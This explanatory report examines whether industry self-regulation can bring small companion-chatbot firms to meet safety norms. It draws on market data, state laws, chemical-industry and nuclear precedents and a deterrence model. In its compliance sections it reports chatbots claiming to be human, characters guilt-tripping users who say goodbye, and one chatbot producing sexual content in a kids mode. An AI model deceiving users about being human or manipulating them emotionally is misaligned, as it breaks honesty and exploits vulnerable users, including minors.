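# Can industry self-regulation make small conversational AI firms meet safety norms?

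## What are small chatbot firms, and what norms are they asked to meet?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user. The character may play a friend, a lover, a mentor or someone from an anime series. It keeps the same name and manner across conversations and brings up what the user told it in earlier ones. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT mostly to get things done, although many also talk to them for company.

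In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a simple chat program that turned users' sentences back into questions. Users confided in it, and their trust alarmed him. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces commercial companion chatbots to Microsoft's Xiaoice, which launched in China in 2014, followed by Replika in 2017 and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022.

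Hundreds of companies now sell companion chatbots. Most are small chatbot firms, meaning companies with few staff and little capital that sell a conversational AI product, usually built on someone else's model. Some are run by one person. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes one such developer, Noé Campo, who built his site, Seewa AI, in three weeks and runs it from a flat in Paris.

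Lawsuits made these products a political issue. In one, since settled, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who took his own life sued Character.AI. Legislators, regulators and child-safety groups now expect chatbot firms to follow safety norms, but disagree about who should write and enforce them. These norms are rules of conduct, such as checking a user's age or responding to talk of suicide, that apply to a firm whether or not a law requires them.

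Under self-regulation, an industry's collective body writes the rules and enforces them without legal powers. It can expel a member or withdraw a badge, but it cannot fine a firm that never joined. Under co-regulation, industry still drafts or runs the rules, but a public regulator approves and can enforce them. A legal backstop is a public authority that acts when a firm ignores the self-regulatory body, such as a consumer-protection agency that takes over a complaint after a company refuses to answer its industry's panel. A company's internal rules fall into none of these categories because nobody outside the company enforces them.

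### The market

Nobody has an exact count of companion apps, and published counts differ by a factor of eight. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 apps that advertised a persistent character, open-ended conversation and generative AI. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend". In July 2026 the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io published a study, covered by the trade publication PPC Land, of 4,346 store listings, 2,882 at Apple and 1,464 at Google. Since 306 apps appear in both stores, that makes about 4,040 products.

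The two counts, taken nine months apart, differ eightfold partly because their methods differ. Brigham and colleagues took at most 249 results for each search term, while Deepsee.io counted a broader class of "character and companion" apps. Both counts leave out companion sites on the open web, which do not need an app store.

Downloads are concentrated in a few apps. On Google Play, ten apps account for about 44 percent of the roughly 610 million downloads in Deepsee.io's set, while 1,265 of the 1,464 listings have 100,000 downloads or fewer. Revenue is even more concentrated. Rijo cites mid-2025 data from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that 337 companion apps earned revenue and a tenth of them took 89 percent of it. Consumers spent $82 million in the first half of that year. If the same split held for those six months, the other 300 or so apps shared about $9 million, an average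 of $30,000 each before model costs. Spending has since grown, with 214 romantic and adult apps alone taking in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the UK companion sector's revenue at about £1.3 billion for 2024. Appfigures counted only $221 million of consumer spending on companion apps worldwide from the category's start to July 2025, so the two figures cannot cover the same set of apps. The gap is probably due to which products each one counts. The market scan *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, for instance, includes a share of Snapchat's traffic and revenue because Snapchat has an AI character inside it. The Appfigures number is the better guide for small firms.

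Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language companion apps have more than 16 million users a day and 68 million a month.

The best-known apps belong to American companies. Luka Inc. owns Replika, and Character Technologies owns Character.AI, which had over twenty million monthly users in May 2026 and filed for bankruptcy protection that October. Glimpse.AI, which runs the app Nomi, is smaller, with seven staff. The people the Bureau interviewed run smaller operations still. They include Campo in Paris, Dennis Colley of HereHaven in Canada, and Rudolf Fancsiki in Romania, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI with his wife. Minh Luong built OpenCharacter on his own in London, reached 100,000 users and sold it to a buyer whose identity is not public. A very small company can therefore have a popular app, and for some products an outsider cannot find out who the owner is.

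### How a small team builds one

Small chatbot firms do not make the language model, which is the expensive part of a chatbot. They can rent one, sending text to a supplier's servers and paying by the amount processed, or they can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, on hired machines. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered four companies to disclose which kinds they used. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* shows that the companies built few of their models themselves. About 67 percent of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones. Hobbyists had adapted and shared every model used by Chub AI, whose characters are often explicit. Even Character.AI had developed only about a third of its models.

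Next the developer writes a character prompt, a block of plain text describing the character the model will play, including its name, age, backstory, way of speaking, and what it will and will not do. The software puts this text in front of every exchange, and the user never sees it.

The firm's software also has to handle memory, because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. It saves the conversation and picks out facts worth keeping, such as "has a difficult boss" or "sister is getting married". Each time the user types a message, the software sends the model the character prompt, the relevant saved facts, the most recent dialogue and the new message, then stores the reply. This is why so many small firms hold their users' intimate conversations in readable form.

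Developers add features that make a chatbot's output seem human. Rijo lists those that plaintiffs catalogued at Character.AI, including typing indicators, programmed pauses, and an occasional "um" in the voice.

The last step is the payment page. Campo gives users ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. They can design a character's looks for free, but reach the paywall when they press "create". Users who go quiet for several days get an automated email based on their last conversation; his example is "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" When the Bureau spoke to him, he had nearly 400 users and was earning about $100 a month. Across the category, fewer than 5 percent of users subscribe.

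Almost everything that distinguishes such a product is text and settings on a server the developer controls. The developer can rewrite a character in minutes without submitting a new version for app store review, and changing the model can be as simple as pointing the software at another supplier. Luong let users plug in their own models, including ones that others had stripped of their safety training. If a store removes the app, the same code can reappear under another name or continue as a website. One girlfriend app on Google Play, CrushAI Chat, has the internal identifier of a QR-code scanner, so its developer may have reused an older listing.

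Apps in this market come and go quickly. Of the 337 apps Appfigures counted, 128 had launched in 2025. Brigham and colleagues found 881 listings in their October search, and 31 had gone by the time they classified them. Any test, rating or certificate therefore describes a product as it was on one day, and whoever runs a safety scheme has to check again or take the firm's word about any changes since.

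### Six norms, and what each takes to build

The first norm is that users should know they are talking to a machine. A firm can add a notice at the top of the chat in an afternoon. Making the character admit it is a machine is harder, because the character prompt pushes the model towards playing a person. The firm has to write an exception into the prompt and then test whether the model still follows it late in a long roleplay.

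The second norm is to check users' ages, and several of the other norms depend on it. A firm can cheaply ask users to tick a box or enter a birth date, but a child can fake either. Stronger checks use an outside vendor to scan a face or an identity document, so the firm has to pay the vendor, handle failures and appeals, and delete sensitive data afterwards. Fancsiki told the Bureau that stronger checks would drive users away.

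Crisis response requires a detector that checks users' messages for signs of suicidal intent. The detector can be a list of words or a classifier, a second, smaller model that scores each message. When it flags a message, the software has to interrupt the role-play and show a helpline that works in the user's country. Word lists miss indirect phrasing and wrongly flag song lyrics, so someone has to keep adjusting them.

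To keep sexual content from minors, a firm needs filters on user messages and model outputs, plus a reliable way to tell which users are minors. Some companies run a separate, stricter model for under-18s.

Meeting the fifth norm, against manipulative engagement, mostly means leaving out messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, rewards for daily visits, and emails in which a character says it misses the user. These are the features a subscription business most wants. The model may also produce guilt trips that nobody programmed, so the firm has to test its output for this norm too.

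The last norm, data protection, is routine engineering for a company that has an engineer available. The work consists of encrypting data, limiting who can read chats, providing a delete button that works, and asking users' permission before training on their conversations.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers, sent a letter demanding that developers adopt policies against outputs that feed a user's delusions. No chatbot statute backed the demand.

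### Which norms are now law

In the United States, chatbot laws have come from the states. In 2026, state legislators introduced around 100 bills on chatbots of all kinds, and governors signed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

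All twelve states require firms to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol that detects talk of suicide or self-harm and refers the user to help. Ten, all but New York and Rhode Island, also set extra duties towards minors, generally to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. In most of these states, the duties begin when the firm knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives firms a reason not to find out. Colorado and Georgia partly address this by requiring firms to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though in Georgia only where the risk of sexually explicit output justifies it. Connecticut bars a firm from offering minors a companion if it could reasonably foresee that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions.

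New York then passed a second, much stricter law, S9051B. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve features that firms may not provide to minors. Some are uncontroversial, such as output that promotes suicide or encourages secrecy. Others are central to the product, including implying a personal relationship with the user, expressing human emotion, flattery, and using personal information the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

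A firm may offer these features only after it has confirmed by an approved method that the user is an adult. Until the state writes detailed rules, a user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. In practice, every New Yorker gets the children's version until an age check confirms they are an adult.

The definition of "operator" covers any person who provides such a system, so it includes a solo developer with a rented model. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, about twenty years of Seewa AI's revenue at the rate Campo described. Splitting the business among several companies may not protect it. If affiliated companies purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that structure would keep the state from recovering what it is owed, a court must hold them jointly liable as far as the law allows.

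California took a more procedural route. Under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, developers must carry out and publish yearly child-safety risk assessments and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) notes that a company in California can point to its "reasonable measures", while New York bans features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad reply might break the law. A small firm that cannot control its supplier's model will find it hard to be confident of meeting New York's standard.

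Two of the norms have limited legal backing. Rules on manipulative engagement mostly protect only minors, and data protection rests mainly on general privacy statutes that predate these products. Outside the United States, Britain regulates some chatbot harms under its Online Safety Act, though Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that addictive or manipulative design remains legal there. Australia has enforceable industry codes.

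### How firms behave now

The useful measure of a norm is its compliance rate, the share of firms or products subject to it that an examiner finds complying. Few such rates exist so far for companion chatbots, and three examinations come closest to providing them. eSafety required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to answer questions about July to September 2025, and published the answers without testing them. Brigham and colleagues followed a fixed script on 30 apps in December 2025 and compared popular apps with obscure ones. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded sessions on five of the most popular apps in November 2025 and marked every manipulative or human-like feature they saw.

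Of the 30 apps Brigham and colleagues studied, 14 showed a visible notice that an AI was producing the content. Nine of them put it at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of sight, and only two kept it on screen throughout. Some chatbots also claim to be human. In November 2026, Phillips published in *The Ticker Tape* the replies of seven chatbots she had asked whether they were human. Five of them, on Character.AI, Nastia, Nomi and Kindroid, more or less claimed to be, one adding "fully flesh and blood". Seven hand-picked replies can't show how common such claims are, but they do show that the problem continued after the first wave of laws.

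None of the four firms in the Australian inquiry had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, users' own statements, or both. Deepsee.io later tested Character.AI, which had by then barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The block held for an account with a child's birth date, but the researchers got full access within minutes by opening a second account on the same phone with an adult's birth date. The smaller platforms that the Bureau reviewed often checked age with a tickbox.

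Only Character.AI told eSafety that it directed users to help when it detected talk of self-harm. Chub AI did not look for such talk, and Nomi screened incoming messages for it on half of its models. Chai's record is unclear. eSafety lists it among the firms that did not refer users to support, but Chai also stated that it handed flagged messages to a different model that offered "resources and de-escalation". Testing could resolve this, but Brigham and colleagues chose, on ethical grounds, not to send suicidal messages. They did type "im depressed" into the apps, and the only response they saw from any app was the character's own reply.

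The age problem makes sexual content a concern. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 2 percent had used a companion app meant for adults. Chub AI told the regulator that it had blocked explicit characters for Australian users, but for a time the message shown in their place included the words "Please use a VPN", a tool that can make users appear to be in another country. *Social AI Companions*, an assessment by the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, concludes that nobody under 18 should use these products. Age-specific modes do not always help. Brigham and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, produced sexual and violent content in its "Kids mode" after prolonged use.

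The evidence is richest on manipulative engagement. Rauh and colleagues counted 87 cases of misleading or missing information in the five apps they studied and 100 cases of skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". When they announced that they were leaving, most of the characters objected, including Nomi's, which wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" These tallies of design features don't show what share of the market behaves this way, and each farewell was a single message. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found emotional manipulation in 37.4 percent of the replies, the Bureau reports. That figure is close to a compliance rate, but it comes from the big apps.

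Campo promised users on his site that their conversations were encrypted and private, but he could read all of them. He admitted this and said he needed to fix it. The developers of three apps in the 30-app sample declared in Google's store that the apps did not encrypt data in transit.

Brigham and colleagues sampled the ten most-reviewed apps, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten at random from everything below, which allows a comparison between popular and less popular apps.

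| Finding, December 2025 to January 2026 | Ten most reviewed | Rest of top 10% (ten apps) | Remaining 90% (ten apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-rated apps that did not ask the user's age | 0 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| Visible notice about AI content | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Age verification through an outside vendor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parental controls inside the app | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Crisis services named in the terms of service | 5 | 2 | 0 |
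| Google listing without an option to request data deletion | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The middle group of apps looks more like the tail than like the first ten. With only ten apps in each column, a difference of one or two isn't meaningful, and the researchers warn against treating the counts as representative. Review counts measure popularity, which is only a rough proxy for company size. For example, Chai is in the first column, but it told eSafety that it had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, compared with 37 at Character.AI. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff.

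Staff numbers explain some of this, since parental controls and outside age verification cost money, but they do not explain a missing notice. The leaders' advantage also exists partly on paper, because a company that asks for a birth date without checking the answer has met the norm only formally.

When pressure leads a large firm to obey a norm that its smaller rivals do not, some of the users the norm protects also move to those rivals. After Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters, teenagers went on Reddit to ask for alternatives, and small developers went there to find them. Colley, who described HereHaven's core users as "16 to 25, give or take", told the Bureau that he was trying to capitalise on the exodus. Campo kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages to advertise on.

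## Why would rival firms police one another?

A company that restrains itself usually loses some business to competitors that don't, as Character.AI did when it turned teenagers away. Yet companies in industries as different as chemicals, forestry and nuclear power have set up bodies that write rules for their members, and a few of these bodies expel members. Firms join mostly out of self-interest, because the whole industry stands to lose something that no single company can protect.

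### What rivals have in common

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Companies with no connection to the plant suffered too. Insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans held a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

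Firms in an industry share a reputation that any one of them can damage. Researchers call this a reputation commons, by analogy with a shared pasture. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured it with the share prices of 735 firms that had chemical operations. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. Over the five days after an accident, the firm responsible lost about 1 percent of its value on average, relative to its expected share price, and considerably more when an employee died. Accidents also hurt other chemical firms. This spillover grew after the Bhopal disaster and shrank after 1989, when the industry launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. A chemical company therefore had a financial interest in how carefully its competitors ran their plants.

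A scandal can also lead to a law that binds every firm. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls the threat of regulation the most obvious pressure on firms to regulate themselves collectively. The chemical producers' association cited this threat as one reason for creating Responsible Care, arguing that companies could cut pollution more cheaply under their own programme than under the government's.

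For companion chatbots, the legal threat is probably stronger than the threat to sales. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, a study of American trade associations, Nash found that codes tend to appear in industries such as chemicals, oil and timber, which mostly sell to other companies. The public hears about their accidents but rarely notices their products. Drug companies have had many scandals, but their customers feel the benefit of a medicine directly, and the industry had no plans for a code when Nash wrote. Chatbot users also judge the product for themselves, and many of them like it. The people most alarmed are parents, attorneys general and legislators, who can hurt a firm even if they aren't its customers.

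Firms have a more private motive when a customer or supplier insists on good conduct. Under Responsible Care, chemical manufacturers had to check how distributors handled their products. Their contracts let them audit a distributor's premises freely, so a distributor with many suppliers could face a different audit from each. In 1991 the distributors' trade association launched its own code, and it later required every member to accept an audit by one outside firm. A distributor that ignored the code put its own contracts at risk, so it could not leave the cost to its competitors. The manufacturers were acting as gatekeepers, companies whose service others need to reach customers. A shop that refuses to stock unrated video games or an app store that removes an app can play the same role.

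### Free riding and adverse selection

The industry's good reputation and freedom from new laws are weaker incentives, because a firm enjoys them whether or not it helped earn them. Firms can therefore free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions to prevent this. In a small group, or one with a few dominant members, one member may value the shared benefit enough to provide it alone.

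Revenue among companion apps is so uneven that a small firm has little at stake in the sector's reputation. Suppose, for illustration, that a scandal cut half a year's spending across the sector by a tenth and every app lost in proportion. The average app outside the top tenth would lose $3,000 of its $30,000, while each of the 34 or so apps at the top would lose around $215,000. If reputation were its only concern, the small firm should refuse any safeguard that costs more than $3,000, even one certain to prevent the scandal. The leading firms have a reason to pay, but they can't buy safeguards for other firms' products.

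Large firms sometimes sustain self-regulation that benefits the rest of their industry. Lenox's later study, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), used ten years of data on chemical firms to examine why members stayed in a programme that also benefited outsiders. The evidence fitted a desire to preserve a generally useful institution better than the pursuit of members-only rewards. Companies such as Dow and DuPont had so much invested in the industry's reputation that leaving might have brought the programme down and cost them more than staying.

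The members of a scheme can do little about outsiders, because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. They may not organise a boycott of a firm that refuses to join, or agree to charge it higher prices. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, defended honest self-regulation in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* but warned that courts would not accept schemes "designed to exclude innovative rivals". A body run by the largest chatbot companies would have to show that its rules protected users and were not a way to drive out cheap competitors. The main punishment left is expulsion, which cannot affect a company that never joined.

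Expulsion does matter for the other standard failure, adverse selection, in which a weak scheme tends to attract firms with bad records because they gain the most from looking respectable. If nobody checks, such a firm can join with almost no effort and, in a lawsuit, cite its membership as evidence of due care. Honest members may also slacken once they have the scheme's badge, a problem economists call moral hazard. As the badge loses its meaning, the best firms have less reason to keep it.

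Some sociologists and management scholars argued that, despite these failures, a trade association could change firms' behaviour without formal punishment. They expected that executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers would come to accept new standards as normal, and the better firms would teach the worse ones cheap ways to improve. Researchers had a chance to test this in the chemical industry.

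### Responsible Care

The American chemical producers' association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but not specific results. For example, a firm had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could set its own target. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association expelled no members in the programme's first decade, and one of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

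King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using a public register in which American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each industry segment and year. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate, so that paint factories, for example, were compared with other paint factories. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but because they were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

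Members tended to be bigger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as Olson's argument suggests. They were also dirtier. Converted into probabilities, the estimates imply that a firm with an average 9 percent chance of membership would have about a 12 percent chance if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier than comparable plants. It would have about a 20 percent chance if it worked in a segment of the industry that was dirtier by the same measure.

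King and Lenox cautiously concluded that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions, but they did not insist that it had done harm. Members improved more slowly than similar non-members, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, but that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

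The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a company could truthfully report great progress under Responsible Care. But firms outside the programme accounted for almost all of the acceleration in reductions after 1989. In one estimate, non-members' annual reductions sped up by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. A report on members alone would have missed this, so a scheme's own progress figures are weak evidence that it works unless somebody also measures the firms that stayed out.

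The study may make members look dirtier than they were, because they may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms did. It also measures only toxic releases, which are one part of what the codes covered. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms. Practically all had become more involved with their neighbours and more demanding towards their distributors, but changes inside the plants varied widely. The programme seems to have changed how companies dealt with outsiders more reliably than how they ran their own operations.

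After 1989, an accident at a member firm did less damage to the share prices of the rest of the industry. Other things changed in those years, so the timing alone proves little, but general trends don't as easily explain the result for members' accidents in particular. Barnett and King suggest that the programme may have worked by reassuring people through plant tours, prepared explanations and advertising. Reassurance is valuable to the industry even if the plants are no cleaner, which helps explain how the same programme could fail King and Lenox's test and pass Barnett and King's. A badge for companion chatbots could likewise calm parents and legislators without changing what the chatbots say.

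The benefit also reached firms that had not joined, which helps the industry as a whole but gives each firm another reason to stay out.

The association did tighten the programme. From 1994 members could have an outside team verify their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. In 1996 the board began giving a committee of its members the names of firms that lagged behind, and some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. After King and Lenox's results became widely known, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification had replaced the old codes.

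The distributors' scheme was stricter from the start. It suspended several companies for missing its first deadline in 1992, and all of them later complied and returned. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after 1998, when companies refused on-site audits. By April 2000 the outside auditor had carried out more than 120 verifications and required three companies to try again, a first-time compliance rate of about 97 percent. That rate covers only firms that agreed to be audited, and it measures whether procedures existed, such as written instructions for unloading a truck, not whether workers followed them. A group of manufacturers thought this insufficient and negotiated a separate inspection for distributors that handled the most dangerous chemicals.

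The threat of expulsion may help keep bad firms out of self-regulation programmes. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied more than 4,000 American firms and four trade-association programmes in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. By Lenox's account, more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox only speculates that this was the cause, and rightly, because the study compared just four programmes. Differences in the industries' customers, technology or the price of cleaner equipment could also explain the results.

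### The nuclear exception

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of industry self-regulation that worked. American nuclear operators founded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The title comes from the realisation of INPO's founding chairman that an event at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

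The chemical companies had said much the same after Bhopal, so shared danger cannot be the whole explanation. King and Lenox point to several differences between the two industries. Nuclear operators were few, so each could know what the others were doing. Government regulation also limited competition, so an operator who spent more on safety did not lose customers to one who spent less. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice INPO showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then did its own inspection. In one case it ordered a shutdown.

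Rees's evidence is a detailed case study. It has no comparison group like the non-members in King and Lenox's data, so it can't separate INPO's effect on safety from the effects of the commission and the operators' fear. Still, the features that Rees and others single out are almost all missing from the chatbot market. Hundreds of firms compete for the same users, many have never heard of one another, and some have owners whom an outsider cannot identify. A nuclear operator, with its licence and reactor, also can't close and reopen under another name within days, as a small chatbot firm might.

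*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, tracked American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had promised to regulate themselves followed through. Facilities under heavy surveillance by regulators were more likely to keep the promise, and those with a poor compliance record were less likely to. Facilities also followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat, which a simple theory of punishment doesn't easily explain. Frequent inspection seems to have helped facilities that already intended to comply.

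### When one firm will obey

All this can be put as a condition for a single firm. Suppose that a safety norm requires a safeguard that costs c, counting both the engineering and the customers it drives away. A firm that goes without may escape notice, or someone may catch it and impose a penalty. If the firm cares only about money, it will obey when

c < q × [min(F, A) + min(L, R)]

where the symbols, all measured over the same period, mean:

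- q, the chance that someone catches the firm and sanctions it
- F, the fine
- A, the firm's assets, meaning what a court could actually collect
- L, the profit the firm loses if a gatekeeper or scheme shuts it out
- R, the cost of coming back under a new name

The term min(F, A) is the smaller of the fine and the firm's assets, because a firm can't pay more than it has. The term min(L, R) is the smaller of the loss from being cut off from customers and the cost of returning in disguise, because the firm will choose whichever is cheaper. The firm multiplies the total by q, the probability that it is caught.

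Take an invented firm for which a proper age check costs $60,000. The law allows a fine of $1,000,000, but the firm has only $100,000. Being shut out would cost it $400,000 in profit, and setting up again under a new name would cost $20,000. If it can return, the most it can lose is $100,000 plus $20,000, or $120,000. If something blocks its return, that rises to $500,000. The expected penalty then depends on the chance of being caught:

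| Invented example, safeguard costs $60,000 | 5 percent chance of sanction | 30 percent chance of sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Firm can return under a new name | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| Return blocked | $25,000 | $150,000 |

The expected penalty exceeds the cost of the safeguard only in the last case, where the chance of a sanction is 30 percent rather than 5 percent and the firm can't return. If the firm can come back for $20,000, the break-even chance of a sanction is 50 percent, so even 30 percent is too low. If it can't come back, the break-even chance falls to 12 percent, so blocking its return is not enough if the chance of a sanction stays at 5 percent.

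Raising the fine to $10 million would not change any number in the table, because the firm cannot pay more than its assets. A legislature that tries to regulate small firms by raising the penalty would run into this limit.

A purely self-regulatory body cannot fine an outsider, so F is zero. If the firm can return under a new name, the most it could lose is $20,000, and it will not pay for a $60,000 safeguard even if detection is certain. If it cannot return, it stands to lose $400,000 in profit, which is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile once the chance of a sanction passes 15 percent. A scheme without legal power can therefore work, but only when exclusion is lasting and causes a large enough loss. In practice this requires a gatekeeper willing to act on the scheme's findings.

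For chatbots, q is close to zero between audits because developers can change their products quickly, and R is low because relaunching an app is easy. To stop a developer from returning under a new name, a gatekeeper has to recognise the person behind it.

Another difficulty is that very small firms may have little to lose from exclusion. Permanent exclusion would cost Noé Campo, the solo developer of Seewa AI, at most $1,200 a year at the rate he was earning. If money were all he cared about, hardly any outside age-verification contract would be worth buying to avoid that loss, though he might still add a notice that the character is an AI. For firms of this size, a scheme can do more by making safeguards cheaper, perhaps through the model's supplier, than by increasing penalties. Removal still protects users from that product, even if the threat of it didn't change the developer's behavior.

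Developers don't always calculate like this. Some obey because they think a norm is right, as the better chemical firms did, and others break it because they have never heard of it. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the way an authority applies pressure can change how sincerely a firm responds. A developer may also overestimate the chance of being caught, at least for a while. The condition is most useful for the firms of most concern to a safety scheme, which know the rule and would rather not pay to follow it.

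### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows about assets

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies, the owner of Character.AI, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. The company listed more than 200 creditors. Families had sued it over the suicides and self-harm of teenagers who used the app.

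Most private lawsuits stop when a company files for bankruptcy, and the plaintiffs join its other creditors. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its laws, but it can't simply collect a fine. What anyone receives depends on how much the company's assets sell for. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. At New York's maximum of $25,000 per violation, that sum would cover 800 violations, on a service with millions of users. The rest of the business was also for sale and may bring in more, but a fine larger than the total takes nothing more from the company.

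The case doesn't show that penalties are useless, since Character.AI had a large business to lose and did shut teenagers out of open-ended chat under pressure. Lawsuits also don't fully explain its collapse, because the company itself listed high costs first. But Character.AI was a giant in this market. If claims against it can exceed what it owns, a firm with two employees and rented servers has far less to pay them with, and may simply stop paying its bills without going to court.

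Bankruptcy can even provide a lawful version of returning under a new name. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer that would keep the platform running, and expected the sale to finish by the end of November or early December. Without a suitable bid, it would wind the platform down. The buyer in such a sale can usually take the assets free of most old claims. The characters and users may then pass to a new owner, while the families who sued are left to share in the sale proceeds.

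## Why did shops start to enforce video game ratings?

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the American video game industry set up in 1994, has no legal powers. But nearly every boxed game sold in the United States carries its label, because console makers and large shops turn away games without one. It took another decade to get shops to act on the label by refusing to sell violent games to children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tracked that change by sending children into shops to try to buy these games, so there is a good record of when shops began to refuse and which ones did not.

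### The threat that created the board

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games such as Mortal Kombat, in which the winner of a fight could rip out the loser's heart. The industry had no common rating system. In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings. The bill would have given the industry a year to devise its own system and allowed the commission to order companies to label their games if it found that system inadequate.

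That spring the game companies founded a trade association, now called the Entertainment Software Association. In July they presented senators with a plan for a ratings board, which opened in September. Congress never passed the bill.

The industry supplied the labels the senators had asked for. But the board's contracts were with publishers, and nothing in them stopped a cashier from selling any game to a 13-year-old.

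### How a boxed game gets its label

A label combines an age category with short descriptors such as "Blood". The categories run from E (everyone) to M (Mature, 17 and over) and AO (adults only).

To get a rating, a publisher answers a long questionnaire about the game's violence, sex, language and gambling. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the board also wants a video of typical play that includes the most extreme scenes. If the disc holds relevant material that players can't normally reach, the publisher must disclose that too.

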